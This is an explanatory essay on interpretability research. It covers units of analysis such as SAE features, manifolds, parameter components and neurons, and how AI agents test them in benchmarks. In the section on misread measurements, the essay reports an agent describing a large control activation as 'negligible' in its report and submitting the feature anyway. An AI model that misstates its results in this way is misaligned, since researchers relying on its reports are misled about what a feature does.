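# Dividing interpretability research between humans who propose units of analysis and AI agents who test them

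## What work is divided between humans and agents?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. It turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. A neuron is one position in a layer's output, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand activations for each input, which one can picture as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions.

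Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but nobody chooses what the trained weights end up doing. Interpretability is the attempt to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, distinguish behavioural work, which compares inputs with outputs, from mechanistic work, which examines how the inside of the network produces the output. Reading activations shows only which of them accompany a behaviour. To learn which ones matter, researchers intervene. In an ablation they remove or overwrite a part and look at what changes in the output. In steering they push the activations in a chosen direction:

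$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice as soon as the patient objects. To steer it, one collects pairs of sentences in which the speaker stands by an assessment in the first and gives in in the second. The direction is the average difference between their activations, and adding it while the chatbot writes should make the chatbot give way less often.

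### Why researchers look past the neuron

All of this requires some idea of what the parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are built into the network's design, and some do seem to represent one thing, such as the neurons in image networks that respond to curves. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

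Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts overlap. Each concept corresponds to a feature, which they take to be a direction in the space of activations. Their introductory example has five features and two dimensions, where at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. When all five features occur often, the trained network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each feature is absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network keeps all five and arranges their directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

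Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. Suppose that only one feature is present, with strength 1. A reading along its own direction correctly gives 1. A reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives cos 144°, about −0.81. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81, but the 0.31 remains as an error. If features are rarely present, such errors are rare too, and they harm the network's performance less than losing three features would. Neither dimension corresponds to a single feature, so a person who inspected the dimensions one at a time would find that each responds to a mix of features.

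The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a real layer could hold far more features than it has neurons, but later layers may not be able to use them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, treats a stored feature as useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite interference. Superposition also remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The trouble with neurons is therefore a good reason to look for other units, but it doesn't show which units to look for.

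### Kind, instance and label

The most popular replacement for the neuron is the feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A claim about such a feature has three levels, which an example from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) illustrates. The kind is the type of unit, here the SAE feature. The instance is one member of that type, here feature 9004 in layer 0 of a Google Gemma-2 model. The label is the description in words. A language model that looked once at the texts on which feature 9004 was most active labelled it as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. An agent, meaning a language model that plans and runs experiments with tools over many steps,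 then tested that label and found that the feature responded mainly to informal French, which the label had missed.

To test each candidate label, the agent writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and rewrites it to address its weakest results. A rewritten label ranked first for about 64 per cent of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, about 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are weaker evidence for rewriting than they seem, because up to four rewritten labels competed against a single original, and if all five were equally good, a rewritten one would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The French case is stronger evidence, because all four rewritten labels mention French and all four ranked above the original.

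Agents also choose instances. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese, and asked each to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a layer's dictionary. The agents wrote their own test texts, compared candidates and submitted a feature number. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, while reference features curated by human experts scored 85.56. Agents came close to the reference in finding features that distinguish the concept from similar ones (92.91 against 98.92), but fell far short in finding features that steer the model towards it (31.47 against 57.75). Humans chose the dictionary, layer, concept and scoring method before the agents began.

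The three levels matter because their errors need different repairs. A bad label can be reworded and a badly chosen instance can be replaced with another entry from the same dictionary, but neither repair helps if the kind is wrong, because every entry is then the wrong sort of thing. It isn't always clear which level has failed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent could not settle on a label for feature 12773 in layer 4, which seemed to fit both code and equations and technical or scientific prose, and flagged the feature as polysemantic. More work on the label will not show whether that SAE happened to learn one muddled feature or whether directions are a poor way to divide up that layer.

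### How agents came to run the experiments

Researchers first inspected neurons by hand. They later automated the labelling, at first with labels from a fixed vocabulary and then with free text written by a trained model, as in OpenAI's 2023 labelling of a language model's neurons. These methods worked in a single pass, collecting the inputs that most activated a neuron and then describing what those inputs had in common. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that such labels are often unreliable as causal explanations without further experiments.

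The same group, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already handed some of that experimenting to a language model. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions, which they wrote themselves so that they would know the correct descriptions. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for South American countries. An agent that sees only inputs and outputs can discover the exception only by trying a South American country, such as Peru. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes an agent testing an artificial neuron for ground transportation. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", sees a high value for "car", and then tries planes and boats to find out how broad the concept is.

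Agents beat the single-pass methods, but the best agent still failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It typically identified the broad pattern but missed local exceptions. Rott Shaham attributed this to insufficient sampling in the irregular regions. Descriptions improved when the researchers supplied relevant inputs to start from.

The group's next system, MAIA, worked on real image networks. It ran on GPT-4V, which handles both text and images, and wrote short programs to retrieve, generate and edit pictures. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one investigation, of a neuron that responded most to pictures of people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA tested facial expressions, chins and neckties separately as explanations. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose.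 Rott Shaham and colleagues judged neuron labels by how well they predicted responses to new pictures. MAIA's labels did better than those of an earlier single-pass method and often matched those of human experts using the same tools. MAIA still needed human steering, because it tended to confirm its first guess and draw conclusions from very few samples.

The agents of 2026 use better models and work mostly on language models, but the task still specifies the unit, as it did in FIND. The unit was a function in FIND, a neuron in MAIA and a dictionary entry for the agents that Tan and colleagues compared. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the components of a circuit, a set of parts that together produce one behaviour. In each round it analyses the last results, states three to five hypotheses and proposes the next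 experiments. It works through the components one at a time but does not decide what counts as a component.

### The research cycle and who does what

Researchers disagree about what should count as a component of a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) considered the parts defined by a network's architecture and found none of them satisfactory. Neurons are polysemantic, and so are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Single layers don't work either, because some representations seem to span several layers. Other candidates include directions in the space of activations, curved surfaces in that space and pieces of the weights. The paper's authors still considered how to divide a network correctly a central problem of the field.

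They describe research as a loop: decompose the network, describe the parts, check the descriptions, and if a check fails, improve either the description or the decomposition. Splitting this loop into six steps makes the labour easier to divide, and SAE features have already been through most of them.

The cycle begins when someone notices something unexplained, in this case neurons that respond to unrelated things. The second step is to propose a kind of unit that would explain it, here directions that outnumber the neurons, with only a few active at a time. That proposal is too vague to be proven wrong, so the third step is to turn it into a measurable claim. If activations are sums of a few dictionary features, the model should work almost as well when such sums replace its activations. The fourth step is to test that claim. Sharkey and colleagues report that with a dictionary of 16 million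 features in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The fifth step, judging the result, is harder than running the test. The dictionary may have been too small or badly trained, in which case the proposed kind of unit is still viable. Or some of what the network represents may not be a sum of directions, in which case no dictionary of this sort will capture it. A linear rule predicts much of the error from the original activations, so the dictionaries are missing something systematic. Sharkey and colleagues took this to mean that the field might need better training methods or a new way of decomposing networks. The sixth step, revision, depends on which explanation is correct.

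| Step | Humans do everything | Humans propose kinds, agents test | Agents also propose kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice something unexplained | Humans | Humans, with agents reporting anomalies | Agents |
| Propose a kind of unit | Humans | Humans | Agents |
| Turn it into a measurable claim | Humans | Humans set the criterion, agents write the experiment | Agents |
| Test it | Humans | Agents | Agents |
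| Judge the result | Humans | Agents apply the criterion, humans decide what it means for the kind | Agents, with human oversight |
| Revise | Humans | Agents revise labels and instances, humans revise kinds | Agents |

The middle column shows the arrangement under study. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar one, on the principle that "humans set criteria and automation applies them". In their scheme, automated tools extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run checks. Humans define the scope, audit a sample, investigate failures and draw the conclusions. The scheme starts by extracting features and circuits, so someone has already chosen those units of analysis.

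The main argument against leaving all the work to humans is the time it would take. The dictionary that Tan and colleagues used has 131,072 features for a single layer. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about eleven working years to examine them, and that would cover only one kind of unit in one layer of one modestly sized model. Comparing several kinds of unit across many models would take many times longer.

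The case for letting agents propose the kinds of unit as well is more speculative. According to Gordon, the MIT group hoped that advanced agents would propose experiments and questions that human scientists had not considered, while the scientists provided only oversight and guidance. This could do more than save time. If networks use concepts for which people have no words, a programme that draws its proposals from human concepts could overlook them. When Elhage and colleagues looked for a definition of "feature", they declined to limit the word to concepts that humans understand. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised, and that ought to count as a feature too.

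"Direction in the space of activations" is a human idea, yet a particular direction may stand for something that no human has named. Human concepts could be dispensable for labels but necessary for kinds, or the other way round. Even if agents took over both, human concepts could still be necessary for deciding what counts as a good explanation. So researchers have to ask, at each step and level, whether human concepts are indispensable or used out of habit. The answer may change as agents improve. In 2023 the best agent could not adequately describe half of a set of small artificial functions, and by 2026 agents were searching dictionaries of more than a hundred thousand features in a working language model.

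## Which units have humans proposed, and what does each predict?

Researchers have turned at least four kinds of unit into measurable claims: features, manifolds, parameter components and neurons.

### Features

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) traces the idea behind the feature to 1996, when Olshausen and Field gave an algorithm only natural images and required it to describe each one as a sum of a few elements. The elements it learned resembled the small oriented edges that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. separately used sparse autoencoders to apply the same approach to language models.

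An SAE computes a coefficient $z_i$ for every feature in its dictionary and rebuilds the activations $x$ from those coefficients:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is the strength with which it is present. $W$ and $b$ are the SAE's own weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

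The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could represent every input with thousands of features, and no single feature would need to be interpretable. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

On this view, each concept is represented by exactly one number, so a feature for Portuguese can vary only in strength. The view predicts that a few features should be enough to reconstruct the activations well, that adding more of $d_i$ should produce more of the same concept, and that enlarging a dictionary that already contains every concept should reveal no new ones.

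Large, systematic reconstruction errors count against the first prediction, and feature splitting counts against the third. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, and at the extreme it could hold one entry for every training example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports splitting in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Nearly all the features came into use whether the transcoders had about 4,000 or about 32,000 of them. A defender of features could reply that concepts come in many sizes, but the network's parts would then depend on the dictionary size the researcher picks.

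### Manifolds

Some concepts don't fit into one number. A curve in a picture can have any orientation from 0 to 360 degrees. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, that each respond to curves within a limited range of orientations. Gorton later trained SAEs on the same network. The resulting features filled most of the gaps between those ranges, but each still covered only a limited range. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, think the network represents orientation as a single loop in the space of activations, and that an SAE splits the loop into pieces because each of its features is a single direction.

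A curve or surface of this sort is a manifold. Fel and colleagues take their formula from Bhalla and colleagues. It keeps the sum from the feature view but changes what goes into it:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

$S$ is the short list of concepts present in the input, and $m_i$ is a point on concept $i$'s manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$. An explanation therefore has to give the concepts present and the position on each one's manifold.

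Fel and colleagues put this into practice with block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which replace each single coefficient of an SAE with a small vector:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g, \qquad z_g \in \mathbb{R}^b$$

$D_g$ is a block of $b$ directions and $z_g$ holds $b$ coordinates, so together they can represent any point in a subspace, a flat region with $b$ dimensions. The manifold is the shape that the points form inside that region. Setting $b = 1$ gives an SAE.

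All three versions of the BSF learn by reducing the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and they differ in how they limit the number of active blocks. The vanilla BSF computes coordinates for every block and keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The Grassmannian BSF does the same, but requires the directions within a block to be at right angles and uses the same directions for reading the activations and for rebuilding them. The group lasso BSF adds a charge of $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert$ to the loss and shrinks every block:

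$$z_g \leftarrow \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g \rVert},\ 0\right) z_g$$

With $\theta = 1$, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), which keeps the proportions between the coordinates the same, while a block with length 0.8 is set to zero. A block's length thus gives the concept's strength, as a coefficient does in an SAE, and the proportions show which version of the concept is present. In DINOv3, a large image network, one block responds to rabbits' faces, and the nose and the eyes lie in different places within that block.

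If a concept is a single direction, a block with sixteen coordinates should use only one. Fel and colleagues measured how many dimensions the blocks for DINOv3 effectively used, and the average levelled off at about three, even when each block had sixteen. This is evidence against the single-direction view, but training also rewards any use of a spare coordinate that reduces the error, so two separate features that often occur together could use several coordinates in one block, just as a concept that forms a surface would.

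Fel and colleagues also made artificial data by adding up single directions, circles, spheres and other known shapes. The three BSFs recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, and an SAE recovered about 53 per cent. Since the data came from the formula that a BSF assumes, this checks the method but isn't evidence about real networks. InceptionV1 is a better test. There, one block with sixteen dimensions stayed active for curves of every orientation. Its largest component, with 59 per cent of the variation, goes round a loop once as the curve makes a full turn. The next, with 18 per cent, goes round twice, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. If some families of curve neurons read from this second component, that would explain why they respond the same way to both, as Olah and colleagues noticed in 2020.

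It would count against the manifold view if blocks with room for more dimensions collapsed to single directions. It would also count against the view if the stretches between observed points were empty, because anyone can draw a smooth curve through a few points.

### Parameter components

Features and manifolds describe what a network represents at some layer, but not the weights that do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the weights instead. Their method builds on Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which they published in 2025 as a successor to an earlier method that needed more compute.

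The weights that turn one list of activations into the next form a matrix $W$, and SPD writes that matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along $V_c$ and writes that amount along $U_c$. If the activations are at right angles to $V_c$, the piece contributes nothing. The sum may have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. (Strictly, a parameter component may group several such pieces, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that single pieces usually made sense on their own.)

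There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum like this. SPD looks for one in which only a few pieces matter on any particular input. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each input. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the output, and 0 means that the piece could go. During training SPD checks these values by scaling each piece with a partly random number:

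$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, one with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40 per cent of its strength, and one with importance 0 can keep anywhere from none to all of it. Training lowers the importance values while keeping the output under $W'$ close to the original.

The random numbers are there to catch pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would wrongly accept these two as unimportant, although the network uses both. Removing only one changes the output, which exposes the mistake.

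Random draws can still miss a harmful combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for one. It adjusts the numbers $m_c$ step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the pieces to withstand these changes. It also adds a penalty for pieces that matter on many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can otherwise share a piece. A leftover term holds whatever part of $W$ the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small.

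Researchers had applied SPD to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. With VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert words to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 came into use and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to "and", "or" and "but". Two other pieces in that layer together make the model attend to the words just before the current one. They act through several attention heads at once, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would find only fragments of the mechanism. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand part of how the model predicts emotions.

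The parameter view predicts that allowing more pieces should not produce more mechanisms. This prediction held up well when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number allowed from half to four times that of their main run. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces came into use each time (on a slightly different count). The view also predicts that the pieces rated unimportant can be removed in any combination, and the evidence for that is mixed. With all its pieces in place, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original model had after about 82 per cent of its training. That figure fell to 27 per cent with random removals, and to between 8 and 12 per cent when every piece below a cut-off was removed.

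Deliberate attacks did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations do wreck the output. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. That may be right, but then the proposal needs a stated limit on how hard a tester may search. Otherwise its defenders could dismiss any successful attack as too harsh while still counting failed ones as support.

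### Neurons and neuron poles

A neuron needs no method to find it, and its activation has a short formula:

$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the layer's simple function. In many recent language models a neuron's activation is a product of two such numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two cases may have nothing to do with each other. To explain them separately, one splits the neuron into two poles:

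$$a_j^+ = \max(a_j, 0), \qquad a_j^- = \max(-a_j, 0)$$

This view predicts that one description will fit each pole and that a given behaviour will depend on only a few poles. Polysemantic poles would be evidence against this view, as polysemantic neurons were, though work in 2026 has reopened the question.

### From Monday to Friday

A feature and a manifold can both fit the same activations, so researchers need a case in which they predict different behaviour, such as the days of the week. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the seven days around a circle in calendar order. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes steering a model from Monday to Friday. Pushing the activations along the straight line between the two days takes them through the middle of the circle,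 which doesn't correspond to any day.

To see what this means in numbers, put the days on a circle of radius 1, each about 51.4 degrees on from the last, with Monday at 0 degrees. Friday is then at about 205.7 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,\ 0) + (-0.90,\ -0.43)\big] \approx (0.05,\ -0.22)$$

This point has length 0.22 and lies at about 283 degrees, halfway between Saturday and Sunday. The midpoint of the arc through Tuesday and Thursday is Wednesday, with length 1. The table gives each day's reading, which is how far each midpoint extends along that day's direction. The first row shows what would happen if the days were seven separate features at right angles to one another.

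| Midpoint between Monday and Friday | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, straight line | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, straight line | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Circle, arc through Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle, arc through the weekend | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

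If a model represents the days of the week as separate features, steering it halfway along the straight line from Monday to Friday should split its output between those two days, without making any other day more likely. If the days lie on a circle, the same steering should give a weak reading for every day, and the weakest for Wednesday. Steering along the arc through Wednesday should produce Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. That arc has four steps and the one through the weekend has three, so a procedure that takes the shorter arc would go backwards through Sunday and Saturday. Monday to Thursday is a cleaner test, because the shorter arc also runs forwards through the week.

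In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments for Goodfire on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, and recorded the probability the model then assigned to each day.

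The probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jumping teleportation. In some of their tests, words unrelated to the task became more likely near the midpoint than any single answer. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's outputs without intervention. The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, with straight lines worse by a factor of 2.8 on average. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *The Shape of Beliefs* when they steered a model's predictions towards number distributions with different means.

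Some of this follows from the set-up. The fitted curve passes exactly through the model's average activation for each day, so steering along it should produce the right days at those points whichever view is correct. Separate features would also produce roughly the jump seen along the straight line. In addition, linear steering overwrote the whole activation, while manifold steering changed only the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most and left the rest of the prompt's information in place. Linear steering may have done some of its damage by erasing that information.

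Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which gives stronger evidence. They chose an orderly sequence of outputs, then searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with a score of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. The shape of the curve is therefore related to how the model gets from activations to answers, at least in a layer close to the output.

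The stretches of the curve between the days may not mean anything. If the whole curve is meaningful, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday should stand for something, such as late on Wednesday or uncertainty between the two days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for such meanings in the same Llama model and didn't find them. They first repeated the steering at layer 2, which leaves most of the model's layers to process the change. The output moved in steps, hardly changing near each day and then switching quickly to the next. It moved smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had.

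They then tested times of day. Prompts with an early or late hour shifted the activations towards the previous or next day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by between one and two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

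When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either. For an even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than for a definite day. This agrees with Balsam's remark that strength along a day's direction often corresponds to the model's certainty. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

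The manifold view of weekdays makes two claims. The first, that the seven days share a small subspace and keep their calendar order in it, is true, and separate features at right angles would not explain it. The second, that a continuous curve joins the days, seems to be the researchers' addition. A block with seven preferred directions fits the evidence better than either an unordered set of features or a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows why activations settle into stable regions, and that the model's bias toward the names of the days accounts for part of the step pattern. Weekdays are also a poor test of continuity, since there are only seven of them. The answer might differ for colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later, or for the orientation of a curve.

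### One winner or several

Balsam thinks different parts of a network suit different kinds of unit, as weekdays and the orientation of curves may. A language model has attention layers, layers of neurons, and a residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. He expects something like block-sparse featurizers to suit the residual stream and parameter decomposition to suit attention. He considers the layers of neurons fairly easy to interpret already, because few neurons are active at a time. He compares this to biologists using several types of microscope on the same cell. A single tool may still win, he says, and some of his colleagues think parameter decomposition could cover the whole network. Goodfire has helped to develop both methods and so has a stake in both, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

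If Balsam is right, the question of which unit a network is made of has no general answer. A comparison would have to specify the part of the network and the purpose of the explanation, and a unit that does worse than another in the residual stream could still do better in attention. The units also have to fit together. A rank-one piece of the weights reads only one direction, so the model needs at least two pieces to read both coordinates of a position in the plane of the weekday circle. Balsam expects that researchers who decompose the weights will want another method to find the geometry that connects the pieces.

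The drawback is that a failing kind becomes easier to defend, because its supporters can always say it was meant for some other part of the network. To prevent this, they would have to assign each kind to a part before the agents start testing. The claim that attention layers consist of parameter components is narrower than a claim about whole networks, but an experiment can still prove it wrong.

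## How do agents test a proposed unit, and how reliable are their verdicts?

Most agents so far have tested SAE features, partly because researchers have published large dictionaries that an agent can search without training anything first. Tan and colleagues built SAEScientist-Bench on one such dictionary. The benchmark records the texts the agents wrote and the measurements they got back, so readers can follow a search from the first guess to the final choice.

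### Searching for Portuguese

In each of 20 tasks, the agent has an hour and a single tool for searching one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can send up to 64 texts at once and get back either the features that respond most strongly to each text or the responses of features it specifies.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began its search for Portuguese with eight passages on different topics and asked for the 80 strongest features on each. The feature it would later submit was on none of those lists. It then asked for the top 500 and added translations and texts about Portuguese vocabulary. By its own account, the eventual winner now appeared on nine of twelve Portuguese lists. With a shortlist in hand, the agent wrote texts on which the candidates ought to differ:

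| Text | Feature 41424 | Feature 68458 | Feature 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese restaurant booking | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about Portuguese | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

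The restaurant booking rules out feature 68458, which responds to one Portuguese text but not the other. The English text counts against feature 41424, which responds more strongly to a description of Portuguese than to either Portuguese passage. Feature 49607 responds weakly, but only to Portuguese and to Galician, a close relative. As a last check, the agent extended a short thank-you phrase into a full sentence. The activation of 49607 rose from 1.01 to 8.48, which suggested that it responds more to connected text than to single words, and the agent submitted it. The agent did not know that the human experts' reference answer was 41424.

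An agent can rule out a candidate that looks right by testing it on a well-chosen text. In the task of finding a feature for cats, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had a candidate that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. The agent then tested the candidate on "copycat killer", where it scored 44.00, and "catalytic converter", where it scored 24.54. The candidate was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent switched to a feature that scored 30.96, 1.27 and 0 on the same three texts.

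### Three scores

Tan and colleagues score the submitted feature on texts and prompts that the agent never saw:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{ref}}}{r + r_{\text{ref}}}$$

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2A - 1)$$

$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T - T_0}{4}\right)$$

Rank sorts all features in the dictionary by how strongly they respond to texts that express the concept. The submitted feature's average position is $r$ and the reference feature's is $r_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference always scores 100. For Activation, $A$ is the chance that a text expressing the concept produces a stronger response than a text that doesn't. Guessing gives $A = 0.5$, which scores zero. For Steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in the steered output. $T$ is the average rating, and $T_0$ is the higher rating from two controls: no steering,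 and steering by the same amount in a random direction. The overall score is the mean of the three scores.

Feature 49607 had an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for the reference, so its Rank score was only 3.97. It scored 100 on Activation, the same as the reference, and 88.75 on Steering, where the reference scored 85. Its overall score was 64.24, compared with 95 for the reference. Whether that result is fair depends on the purpose. The low Rank score matters to someone looking for the model's main representation of Portuguese, because hundreds of other features respond more strongly. But 49607 would work just as well as the reference for detecting Portuguese or making the model write it.

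The table gives averages over all 20 tasks for four of the ten agents, including the best on each measure and the weakest overall.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

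Kimi K3 leads Opus 5 by less than the standard deviation of its own scores between runs (1.87), so the ranking of the top two is uncertain. Agents that searched more did not reliably score higher. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and tested 32 candidates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and tested 67 but scored lower, at 59.57.

### Misread measurements

Some of the worst results came from agents that ran the right experiment but submitted a feature that had failed it. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had scored 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one, which alone should have ruled it out. Its overall score was 13.9, with zero for steering. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that responds to reports of clinical symptoms, used a patient history without any symptoms as a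 control, and its candidate scored 70.25 on it. The agent called this response negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which apparently responds to the format of clinical documents. When Tan and colleagues steered with it, a request for a self-introduction produced a rambling medical history.

A fixed rule could catch the Portuguese mistake, for example by rejecting any feature that responds more to a control than to the target. Other mistakes happen because nobody thought to write the text that would reveal them. The features that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted for Portuguese did not respond to an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did respond to an English warranty statement.

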